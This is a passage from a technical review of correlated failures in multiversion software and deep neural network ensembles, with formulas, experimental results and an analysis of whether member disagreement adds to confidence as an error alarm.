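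In the same example, detection can catch many errors that voting can't correct. In about 40% of the cases where the majority of five is wrong, at least one of the five is right, and its disagreement could raise an alarm. Detection would be nearly perfect if the failures were independent.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a majority vote is still better on average than a single version if no input has a difficulty above one half, and adding versions keeps improving it. However, it takes more versions than it would if they failed independently. In one of their illustrations, versions that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs have to form a system that fails less than once in a billion. This takes seventeen versions under their model, compared with five under the independence formula.

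### Applying the model to networks with different seeds

The random draw is an idealization for programmers, because nobody picks a team at random from all possible teams, and programmers in the same industry share textbooks and habits. The assumption is almost literally true for a deep ensemble. Once an engineer has fixed the training data, architecture and training procedure, only the seed varies, so members with independently chosen seeds are independent draws from one process. Here $\theta(x)$ is the share of seeds that produce a network that gets $x$ wrong.

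The Eckhardt–Lee result applies directly to members that differ only by seed. Unless every image is equally hard, they will on average fail together more often than independence predicts. This follows from drawing all the members from the same process and testing them on inputs of unequal difficulty, and it doesn't depend on any particular weakness of neural networks.

The model also covers the errors that matter most to an alarm. Replace "fails" with "gives wrong class $k$ a confidence above the alarm threshold", and let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that a randomly seeded member does this. The chance that all $M$ members make the same confident mistake on $x$ is

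$$\sum_k q_k(x)^M,$$

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If 90% of seeds confidently choose the same wrong class, five members all do so with probability 0.59. If the 90% splits evenly between two wrong classes, the probability that all five agree on one of them falls to about 0.04. Every member is still wrong 59% of the time, but they usually disagree about the wrong answer. Hard inputs are therefore most dangerous when they push all the networks towards one particular mistake.

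Consistent labelling mistakes in the training data would bring $\theta$ close to 1 on the affected images. The letter "I" in the experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which looks like a 1, is a milder case. Adding members would make the ensemble's answer on such inputs more stable but no less wrong. Researchers study how many such inputs there are by measuring the correlation between networks' errors.

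The difficulty $\theta(x)$ is easier to estimate for networks than for programs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely estimate it for software, because that would take many separately developed programs. Training 50 more networks takes only computing time. If 49 of the 50 misread the same labelled image, its difficulty is near 1, and an ensemble of five from the same process will probably misread it too. The estimate only covers labelled inputs, so it helps little with unusual ones that nobody collected.

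### How different methods could do better than independence

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, all the versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each version to come from a different one, such as another programming language or testing method. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a version from method $A$ and a version from method $B$ both fail is

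$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for $A$ tend to be easy for $B$, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

With the earlier numbers, suppose that each method has a difficulty of 0.9 on its own separate 1% of inputs and 0.001 everywhere else. Each version still fails on about 1.0% of inputs, but two versions from different methods fail together on only about 0.002%, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently and 0.81% for two versions from the same method.

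Even when the covariance is positive, mixing methods usually helps. Because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative,

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right).$$

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than $AA$ and $BB$ pairs do on average. But if $B$ produces much less reliable programs than $A$, two versions from $A$ may be safer than a mixed pair. Littlewood and colleagues add that the advantage of mixing methods doesn't automatically carry over to majority voting, where using three different methods can do worse than using one.

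In experiments, versions have failed together less often than independence would predict, but only in special circumstances. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in data from a study they call contrived, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors. Bishop describes a more natural case involving two reactor-protection programs. A fault in one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. Engineers would need to know a good deal about how their versions fail before relying on this effect.

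Under the extension, members of a deep ensemble that differ only by seed have the same difficulty function. The covariance of their difficulty functions therefore equals the variance, and on average they can't fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A particular pair might complement each other by chance, and an engineer could look for such pairs using labelled data. Making such pairs likely by design requires changing something other than the seed.

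### Whether experiments could ever justify assuming independence

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covered only one task, and suggested that engineers might still reach the reliability they needed by using more versions and a model that allows for joint failures. Butler and Finelli (1991) were stricter, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours.

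Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, a given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. Now suppose that the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years covers fewer than 900,000 hours, so it would most likely end without a joint failure. Engineers who took this result as evidence of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about a thousand.

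A better formula for dependence doesn't solve this. A majority vote among three versions fails whenever any two of them produce the same wrong output, so the system can't be more reliable than its worst pair. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers must either show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes far too much testing, or assume that it does. Experiments on less reliable software can disprove a model of dependence but can't establish that it holds for software that almost never fails.

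Their argument is convincing for the extreme reliability that aviation demands. It is less of an obstacle to measuring ensembles of neural networks, which fail much more often. If five members share an error on 0.59% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 labelled images will contain about 59 examples. That is enough to measure how much a typical ensemble's failures overlap, but not to support a claim that shared errors occur only once in ten million inputs.

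### Whether dependent versions are still worth having

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that versions fail together and asked whether a budget is better spent on several ordinary versions or on one very good one. He concluded that several versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single version, and that they are cost-effective in the long run where failure is expensive.

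The 1986 data give him some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate that the average single program failed on about 698 cases in a million, while the average group of three, with majority voting, failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one case in a million. Reliability varied widely, though, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

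Littlewood and colleagues object to Hatton's next step, that the advantage of several versions grows as the versions get better. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time. The advantage of voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose to 59-fold after they had removed ten programs. The overall trend supports Hatton, but in the NASA data the advantage was mostly smaller where single programs were more reliable. Voting reduced failures only by a factor of two in the operating condition where single programs were most reliable, compared with a factor of 64 in a condition where they failed about 170 times as often.

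Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting trends show that nobody can predict the benefit of redundancy from the quality of the versions alone. This matters for networks because developers retrain and improve them all the time. A new training method might remove the mistakes that members make separately and leave the ones they share. The ensemble would then be more accurate, but its alarm would catch a smaller proportion of the remaining errors. Developers therefore need to measure the benefit of redundancy again for each new generation of members.

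### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools and asked each for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Most of the others never produced a usable program.

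Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random cases. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, about 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. That ratio is smaller than in 1986, but the excess is 29 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Using a different language or coding tool didn't reliably prevent programs from failing on the same cases. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points,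 which can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote. In 11,844 of the groups, the vote was never wrong. They describe this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

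Their figures are consistent with 18 of the 21 faulty programs all failing on the same 419 cases. If so, those cases account for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures and almost all of the 131 that remain after voting. Voting removed nearly every other failure, including about 10,000 from the worst program, but reduced failures on the shared cases by only a sixth.

The same figures are more encouraging for detection. On the 419 shared cases, the majority is wrong in 5,406 of the possible groups of three, but all three programs are wrong in only 816 of those. In the other 4,590, or 85%, the third program is right, so an alarm that compares outputs would detect the disagreement. The alarm would work well on these cases, where the vote does poorly, because they are only moderately difficult, with 18 of the 48 programs failing ($\theta$ of about 0.38). If 45 of the 48 had made the same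 mistake, the alarm would have missed more than four fifths of the wrong votes.

The experiment covers one small task, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give different counts. The models also have overlapping training data and, in some cases, the same developer, and in that respect they are more like the members of a deep ensemble than the 1986 students were.

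## The case that disagreement adds little to a network's own confidence

The programs in the 1986 experiment gave answers without any measure of confidence. A neural network attaches a probability to every answer, so an engineer can flag low-confidence answers without training a second network. Disagreement between networks adds value only when it catches errors that this simpler check misses.

Sceptics agree that averaging several networks gives better predictions. They doubt that disagreement between the networks adds much to the warning that each network's own confidence provides, because the networks tend to disagree on the same inputs for which each has low confidence.

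### Disagreement at equal confidence

Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance among them:

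$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_M).$$

If unfamiliar inputs make ensemble members disagree more, as advocates claim, the variance between their predictions should be higher on shifted images even when their average confidence is no lower.

The test used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The shifted images came from newly collected versions of both test sets, from distorted copies, and from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

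Variance was higher on the shifted images, but so was the average uncertainty of the individual members. When Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average member uncertainty, almost all of the difference in variance disappeared. The remaining difference was about 1% in their two main examples, and in most other cases it was either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. There were a few large exceptions, such as an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks on the noisiest images, but they followed no consistent pattern.

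This isn't true of every method. Abe and colleagues ran the same comparison on a small one-dimensional problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty they could calculate exactly. The model's equivalent of the variance was much higher far from the data, even at equal levels of noise.

The finding has an important limit for error alarms because it compares familiar images with shifted ones, not right answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example, five members at 0.98 have the same average uncertainty as three at 0.98 and two at 0.02, but the divided ensemble's answer is much less trustworthy. Disagreement can therefore provide a lot of information beyond a typical member's confidence. It can less easily provide any beyond the confidence of the averaged prediction, which the disagreement has already lowered from 0.98 to 0.60.

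### What the variance measures

Abe and colleagues also explained that the variance measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Lower scores are better, and on every input the ensemble's score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance.

To test whether a larger network improves predictions on the same images as an ensemble does, one study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same design. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on its newly collected version. Image by image, their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new data. That is about as similar as expected from two ensembles, or two large networks, of equal quality. The study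 concluded that disagreement among an ensemble's members mostly shows where a larger network would do better.

Abe and colleagues also compared accuracy and calibration on shifted data, using 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks as well as their own. Ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single networks that performed equally well on familiar data. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that doubling a network's filters didn't give it an ensemble's calibration under heavy distortion. A network with twice as many filters isn't necessarily as good as an ensemble on familiar data, and Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that were. On the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, however, ensembles kept some advantage in expected calibration error, the measure that Ovadia and colleagues used.

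Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this explanation for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer learns. When each model has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many models, $h_\infty$, is the same as a single infinitely wide model. The variance of a model's prediction $h(x)$ across random draws is therefore

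$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = E\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right],$$

which is the average squared change in the prediction from making the model infinitely wide. If the infinitely wide model is wrong and the smaller ones closely match it, the variance is small and the error is silent.

Dern and colleagues urge caution about using ensembles in safety-critical settings. Their proof supports the earlier experiments, but it covers a simplified model that predicts numbers, and Dern's coauthors, Cunningham and Pleiss, also worked on those experiments.

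If larger networks have less to gain from averaging, they should also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found this in simple networks trained on MNIST digits. Wider networks disagreed less but were about as accurate. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, averaging away differences before they reach the output, but says other explanations are possible.

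Disagreement can shrink without becoming a worse alarm. In the MNIST test, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap between the uncertainty scores for the two kinds of image shrank. An engineer who replaced small members with large ones but kept the old threshold could miss many of the inputs the alarm used to catch, although a new threshold might catch them again.

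### Tests of disagreement as an alarm

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests this more directly by comparing disagreement with confidence as a way to detect unfamiliar images. The task was to use five ResNet-50 networks to distinguish images in 200 ImageNet classes from nine sets of unfamiliar images, including medical pictures and random noise. The table shows the percentage of one group that each score misclassifies when its threshold gets 95% of the other group right, so lower is better.

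| Score | Average over nine sets | iNaturalist (nature photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| Average member entropy | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Entropy of the mean | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Disagreement | 78.8 | 90.1 |

The ensemble was useful here, but its members' disagreement was not the reason. Averaging the members' entropies, which ignores disagreement, worked about as well as taking the entropy of their mean prediction and better than using a single network. Xia and Bouganis point out that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. On most of the unfamiliar images they were unsure, so they could not disagree much.

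Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the same overlap in many other methods. They compared twelve methods, including deep ensembles, that produce several predictions for each image, and measured how similarly disagreement and average entropy ranked the images. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. They estimated that the data themselves could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

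They also tested how well uncertainty scores identify wrong answers, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Most methods, including deep ensembles, scored within 0.014 of an ordinary single network. But all their networks used pretrained ResNet-50 backbones, so the ensemble's members may have been more alike than networks trained from scratch. A high correlation across all images could also hide differences on the few that matter most.

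A single network can also match an ensemble if it learns to estimate its own uncertainty. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares such a network, MoDEX, with an ensemble of five ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10. At identifying misclassified images, MoDEX scored 99.18 out of 100 and the ensemble 99.32, both so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate them. MoDEX was clearly better at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, scoring 91.58 against the ensemble's 84.77.

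In the brain-scan results, disagreement rose much more than a single network's uncertainty on badly degraded scans. But Shet and colleagues compared percentage changes in two different quantities and didn't check whether disagreement still rose among scans with equal member uncertainty. Their results therefore don't show that disagreement catches errors that a well-chosen confidence threshold would miss.

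Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account of what disagreement measures. They retrained networks many times with different seeds and with randomly reweighted training examples. In their experiments, the seeds accounted for more of the uncertainty due to limited data than the reweighting did. An ensemble captures the part that comes from seeds, which helps explain why ensembles work well in practice. But their theory assumes the model can represent the true probabilities and the training data reflect them, so it leaves out the systematic mistakes that members share. They also didn't test whether disagreement catches errors that confidence misses.

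### Why more members can make disagreement less useful

Bernardino and Aparicio used a simple mathematical model to ask how much disagreement could add to a network's own confidence. They asked because people who check for deepfakes can review only a small share of a detector's decisions, so they need a score that puts the likely errors first.

In their model, each case has a true label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and is either ordinary ($z = 0$) or shifted ($z = 1$). Member $m$ gives the log-odds

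$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m.$$

The first term points towards the right answer. The second, $u$, is a random ambiguity that all members share, with variance $s^2$. The third is each member's own noise, whose variance $\tau_z^2$ may be larger in shifted cases.

Suppose that the ensemble answers according to the sign of the average log-odds, and that this average is a distance $r$ from zero. The argument then has three steps:

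1. Widely scattered members suggest that the case is shifted. Scatter says nothing else about whether the answer is wrong.
2. Averaging divides the members' own noise by $M$ but leaves the shared ambiguity untouched, so the variance of the average around $y\mu$ is $v_z = s^2 + \tau_z^2/M$. The chance of an error is

$$q_z(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\mu r / v_z}}.$$

3. As $M$ grows, $v_0$ and $v_1$ both approach $s^2$, and the two error rates converge. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the error rate in shifted cases exceeds the rate in ordinary ones by at most

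$$\frac{0.23}{M}\cdot\frac{\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2}{s^2}.$$

As an ensemble gains members, it becomes easier to tell which cases are shifted, but knowing this matters less. With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, which are among the values used, knowing whether a case is shifted can change the chance of an error by at most 13 percentage points with five members and 1.3 points with fifty.

The bound limits the absolute difference, but for rare and dangerous errors the ratio can matter more. With $\mu = 1$, $r = 1$ and five members, the formula gives an error rate of 0.057% in ordinary cases and 0.77% in shifted ones. The shifted rate is about 13 times as high, although the difference is less than one percentage point. With fifty members, the rates are 0.036% and 0.055%.

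Bernardino and Aparicio then simulated 40 combinations of ensemble size and scatter, with 3 to 50 members and 200 repeated studies for each combination. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases. The ensembles were wrong on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, so a perfect ranking would usually have caught every error. In all 40 settings, ranking by disagreement alone caught a smaller share of the errors than ranking by entropy, with a gap of 13 to 65 percentage points.

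Disagreement came closest to entropy where shifted cases had six times the scatter of ordinary ones, but even there it fell short by 13 points with three members and by 57 with fifty. A likely reason is that larger ensembles average away the errors caused by members' individual noise, leaving those caused by the shared ambiguity, which doesn't make members disagree.

For an engineer, the fairer test is how much scatter adds to confidence when the two are combined. A score based on the formula for the error rate gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. A simpler combination, fitted to validation data, gained little over entropy and sometimes did worse.

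The study didn't test any trained network, and its model leaves out systematic errors that all members share. Its proof applies to averaged log-odds, but its simulations averaged probabilities. The assumptions favour entropy, because most errors in the model fall close to the boundary between the two answers, where entropy is highest. The shared ambiguity alone would have to be four standard deviations from zero, which happens in about three cases in 100,000, to make an ensemble as confident in a wrong answer as it typically is in a right one. The simulations show that disagreement can be a poor substitute for entropy, but they provide almost no evidence of how often real networks are confidently wrong together.

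### Counting the same warning twice

Because of this overlap, a hazard analysis that lists confidence and disagreement as separate barriers can count many of the same warnings twice. Suppose an ensemble makes 100 errors on a test set. A confidence threshold flags 60 of them and a disagreement threshold flags 50. If the two were independent, the disagreement threshold would flag half of the 40 errors that the confidence threshold missed, leaving 20 silent failures. But if 45 of the 50 errors flagged for disagreement were also flagged for low confidence, the disagreement threshold would catch only five more, leaving 35 silent failures.

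The combined coverage is

$$C_{\text{both}} = C_{\text{conf}} + (1 - C_{\text{conf}})\,C_{\text{extra}},$$

where $C_{\text{extra}}$ is the share of the errors missed by the confidence alarm that disagreement catches. In the example it is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%, not the 50% that disagreement achieves by itself. Engineers can measure it on labelled data by looking only at errors with high confidence.

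Evaluators also need to count false alarms. Suppose adding a disagreement alarm catches five more errors but also flags 300 more correct answers. A confidence alarm adjusted to flag 305 more answers might catch just as many errors. Disagreement adds something only if it catches more errors than confidence alone for the same total number of alarms.

How much is double counted depends on which confidence the analysis has already credited. A first barrier that uses the averaged prediction already reflects disagreement among the members. If the barrier uses only one member's confidence, the other members may provide new information. Replacing that barrier with an alarm on the averaged prediction would use this information without claiming a second, independent barrier.

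### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that the main results describe averages over whole datasets, while an alarm has to catch particular errors that may be rare. Xia and Bouganis found an exception that supports this reply. Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images that other researchers had selected because a trained network was confident about them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually confident on these images too, so they could still disagree. Confidence alarms are weakest on this kind of input, but because the images were deliberately selected, they don't show how common such inputs are in use.

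Two ensembles can also have the same entropy but different disagreement. In the earlier example of four members at 0.98 and a fifth at 0.60, the mean is 0.904. Five members all at 0.904 have the same mean and entropy but no disagreement. If answers are wrong more often in the first case than in the second, disagreement is useful in addition to entropy. The image studies above don't settle how often this happens.

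Another reply is that an engineer who can't train a larger network may have good reason to use five smaller ones. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. This supports using the networks' averaged prediction, but not treating their disagreement as additional information.

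The best evidence that some errors show up mainly in disagreement comes from language models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared five models of similar size from different developers on ten tasks. They estimated a model's own uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much its answers varied. Even among the 5% of answers with the least variation, disagreement with the other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong.

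On seven of the ten tasks, disagreement alone was worse than self-consistency at identifying which answers to reject. Adding the two beat self-consistency on all ten, even though Hamidieh and colleagues kept the total number of sampled answers the same. This is good evidence that other models can provide information beyond one model's own confidence. But the combined score is a single measure of total uncertainty, much like the entropy of an averaged prediction, so it doesn't justify counting disagreement and self-consistency as two independent barriers.

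The method worked best on tasks where the models gave similar right answers and varied wrong ones. A factual question has many possible wrong answers, so two mistaken models will often give different answers.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a less computationally demanding check, measuring how improbable the words of one model's answer are under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 model pairs. In one pair of similarly sized models, the first model's entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the measure from the second model scored 0.90.

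Checking with a second model didn't always help. When one Llama model answered trivia questions, the surprisal it assigned to its own answers scored 0.89, while the surprisal a second model assigned to them scored only 0.77. The models in each pair also differed in size, developer or both, as well as in seed. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can agree too much and understate their uncertainty, and members of a deep ensemble usually have exactly the same training data.

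## How different independently trained networks really are

The members of a deep ensemble share their training data and design, so any benefit from comparing them has to come from their different random seeds. Changing the seed changes a network's weights almost completely, but this helps an alarm that compares the members' outputs only if it also changes which inputs each network gets wrong.

### Weights and functions

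Networks with different weights can behave identically, because the hidden units in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same. A layer of 100 units has more than $10^{157}$ possible orderings. Researchers therefore compare networks in *function space*, using their predictions on the same inputs instead of their weights.

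Fort and colleagues compared both the weights and the predictions of independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10 they trained two small convolutional networks, which reached 64% and 71% accuracy, and a ResNet20, which reached 90%. They repeated some of the tests with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They compared weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Their measure for predictions was the share of predicted labels that differed.

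Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks trained from different random starts had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more. Both the starting weights and the random order of the data contributed to these differences, but the starting weights contributed more.

Fort and colleagues also traced a curved path through the space of weights from one trained network to another, along which the training loss stayed low. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predictions changed. This supports the advocates' claim that many different functions fit the same training data about equally well.

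### Separate seeds compared with samples around one solution

Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one, so researchers have looked for ways to get several sets of predictions from a single run. Fort and colleagues tested four. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions, applied dropout, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. One kind treated each weight separately, and the other followed the main directions in which the weights had varied together.

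A less accurate network disagrees with a good one more often because it makes more mistakes, so a fair comparison has to account for accuracy. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement between a reference network and a second network by the second network's error rate. They plotted the result against the second network's accuracy and called the plot the *diversity–accuracy plane*.

Two theoretical curves help to interpret the plot. Let the reference network have accuracy $a^*$ and the second network accuracy $a$, in a task with $C$ classes. If their errors are independent and each wrong label is equally likely, they disagree on a fraction

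$$d_{\text{upper}} = a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of inputs. The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the last covers inputs on which they make different mistakes. The lower curve describes a second network that merely copies the reference and then changes some labels at random, which costs accuracy:

$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

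For ten classes, a reference network with 90% accuracy and a second network with 85%, the two curves give disagreement rates of 23.3% and 5.6%. Dividing these by the second network's 15% error rate gives their heights on the plot, 1.56 and 0.38.

Separately trained networks disagreed more than networks of the same accuracy produced by any of the four sampling methods. The gap widened on harder tasks and with stronger networks, and it was also large on unfamiliar images. When Fort and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, Jensen–Shannon disagreement was 0.384 among separately trained networks, 0.155 among samples in random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 among samples from the two bell curves.

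These results are strong evidence that training from separate seeds is a better source of disagreement than sampling around one solution. They don't show that the separately trained networks fail independently, since even those networks fell short of the upper curve, which is where independent errors would have put them.

### What disagreement implies about joint failure

The disagreement fraction also limits how much two networks' errors can differ. Suppose two networks each err at rate $e$ and give different labels on a fraction $d$ of inputs. Let $J$ be the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong.

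1. Each network is wrong alone on $e - J$ of inputs, so exactly one of them is wrong on $2(e - J)$.
2. Whenever exactly one is wrong, their labels differ, so $d \ge 2(e - J)$.
3. Rearranging gives

$$J \ge e - \frac{d}{2}.$$

If two networks are each wrong on $e$ = 10% of inputs and give different answers on $d$ = 12%, both are wrong on at least 4% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Their *error correlation* is then at least one third. This is the Pearson correlation between two indicators, one for each network, that are 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

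For an alarm, it matters whether the two wrong labels match. Let $D$ be the fraction of inputs on which both networks are wrong but choose different labels. Those inputs add to the disagreement, so $d = 2(e - J) + D$, and therefore

$$J = e - \frac{d}{2} + \frac{D}{2}, \qquad J_{\text{same}} = J - D = e - \frac{d}{2} - \frac{D}{2}.$$

The fraction of inputs that both networks get wrong is therefore at least $e - d/2$, and the fraction on which they give the same wrong label is at most $e - d/2$. In the example, $e - d/2$ is 4%.

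For example, Doran and Reif's two digit classifiers averaged 101 errors and disagreed on 158 images, so the formula gives 22. That is between the 25 images both networks misclassified and the 19 to which they gave the same wrong digit.

An engineer can use the same reasoning to estimate detection coverage. If a system outputs one network's answer and raises an alarm whenever the other network differs, it flags at least $d/(2e)$ of the first network's errors. In the example, it flags at least 60% of those errors and raises false alarms on up to 6% of all inputs. For two equally accurate networks, $d/e$ is the height on Fort and colleagues' plot, so coverage is at least half that height.

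The maximum also applies to larger ensembles, because whenever all five members give the same wrong label, every pair does too, though unanimous errors may be much rarer than the maximum. Measuring the error rate requires labelled data, unlike measuring $d$, so an engineer can't calculate either limit from disagreement alone. If new operating conditions raise the error rate from 10% to 20% but disagreement only from 12% to 15%, the minimum for joint errors rises from 4% to 12.5%, even though the alarm sounds more often.

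### Direct measurements of shared errors

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs to explain why years of reusing the same test images hadn't led to serious overfitting. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

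If $\eta$ is this share, the fraction of inputs on which both networks are wrong is exactly $(e_1 + e_2 + \eta - 1)/2$. The table applies the formula to the ImageNet classifiers and to 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Mania and colleagues picked at random from an automated search for good architectures.

| Networks | Average error rate | Both right or both wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Share of one network's errors that another also makes |
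|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ImageNet classifiers | 24.4% | 85% | about 17% | 5–6% | 69% |
| 20 CIFAR-10 networks | 3.2% | 97.5% | about 2% | 0.1% | 61% |

The ImageNet classifiers failed together about three times as often as independent networks would, and the CIFAR-10 networks about 19 times as often. This difference comes mostly from the CIFAR-10 networks' higher accuracy rather than from greater dependence between them. When individual errors are rare, independent networks would almost never fail together, so even a moderate overlap is many times what chance would produce. The two groups have similar shares of errors in common and similar error correlations, about 0.6.

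Error figures for pairs of classifiers are a poor guide to how often larger groups fail together. All 66 ImageNet classifiers were wrong on 4.7% of the images, which account for about a fifth of the average classifier's errors. Suppose every image were either easy for all the classifiers or equally hard for all of them, with independent errors on the hard ones. To match the pair figures, each classifier would have to fail on about 69% of the hard images, and all 66 would then practically never fail together. Some hard images must therefore be much harder than others, with a chance of error close to 1. A few may be mislabeled in the test set. The classifiers may also have chosen different wrong answers among the 1,000 classes, in which case comparing their answers would still show that something was wrong.

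Mania and colleagues compared different designs, not different seeds, but the model of Littlewood and Miller lets us extend their results to seeds. In that model, versions from different processes fail together no more often, on average, than versions from the same process. If someone retrained each of the 66 classifiers with a new seed, we would therefore expect the two copies of each design to share errors on at least 17% of images, averaged over the designs.

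### Shared errors on unfamiliar images

The argument for detection depends most on unfamiliar inputs, where members are supposed to disagree. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) took 16 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on images unlike their training data. Some showed only the edges of an object, some a black silhouette, and some combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks and ten human volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories.

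Their measure, *error consistency*, is a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that chance would produce given their accuracies, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means that the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. For two observers with equal error rates, the value equals the error correlation.

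On all three kinds of image, the networks were more consistent with one another than the volunteers were. Consistency was higher on average within a family of networks, but it was also high between families. The highest value, 0.793 on the edge images, was between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet, which are from different families. If two networks had that consistency and each erred on 10% of inputs, they would share 81% of their errors.

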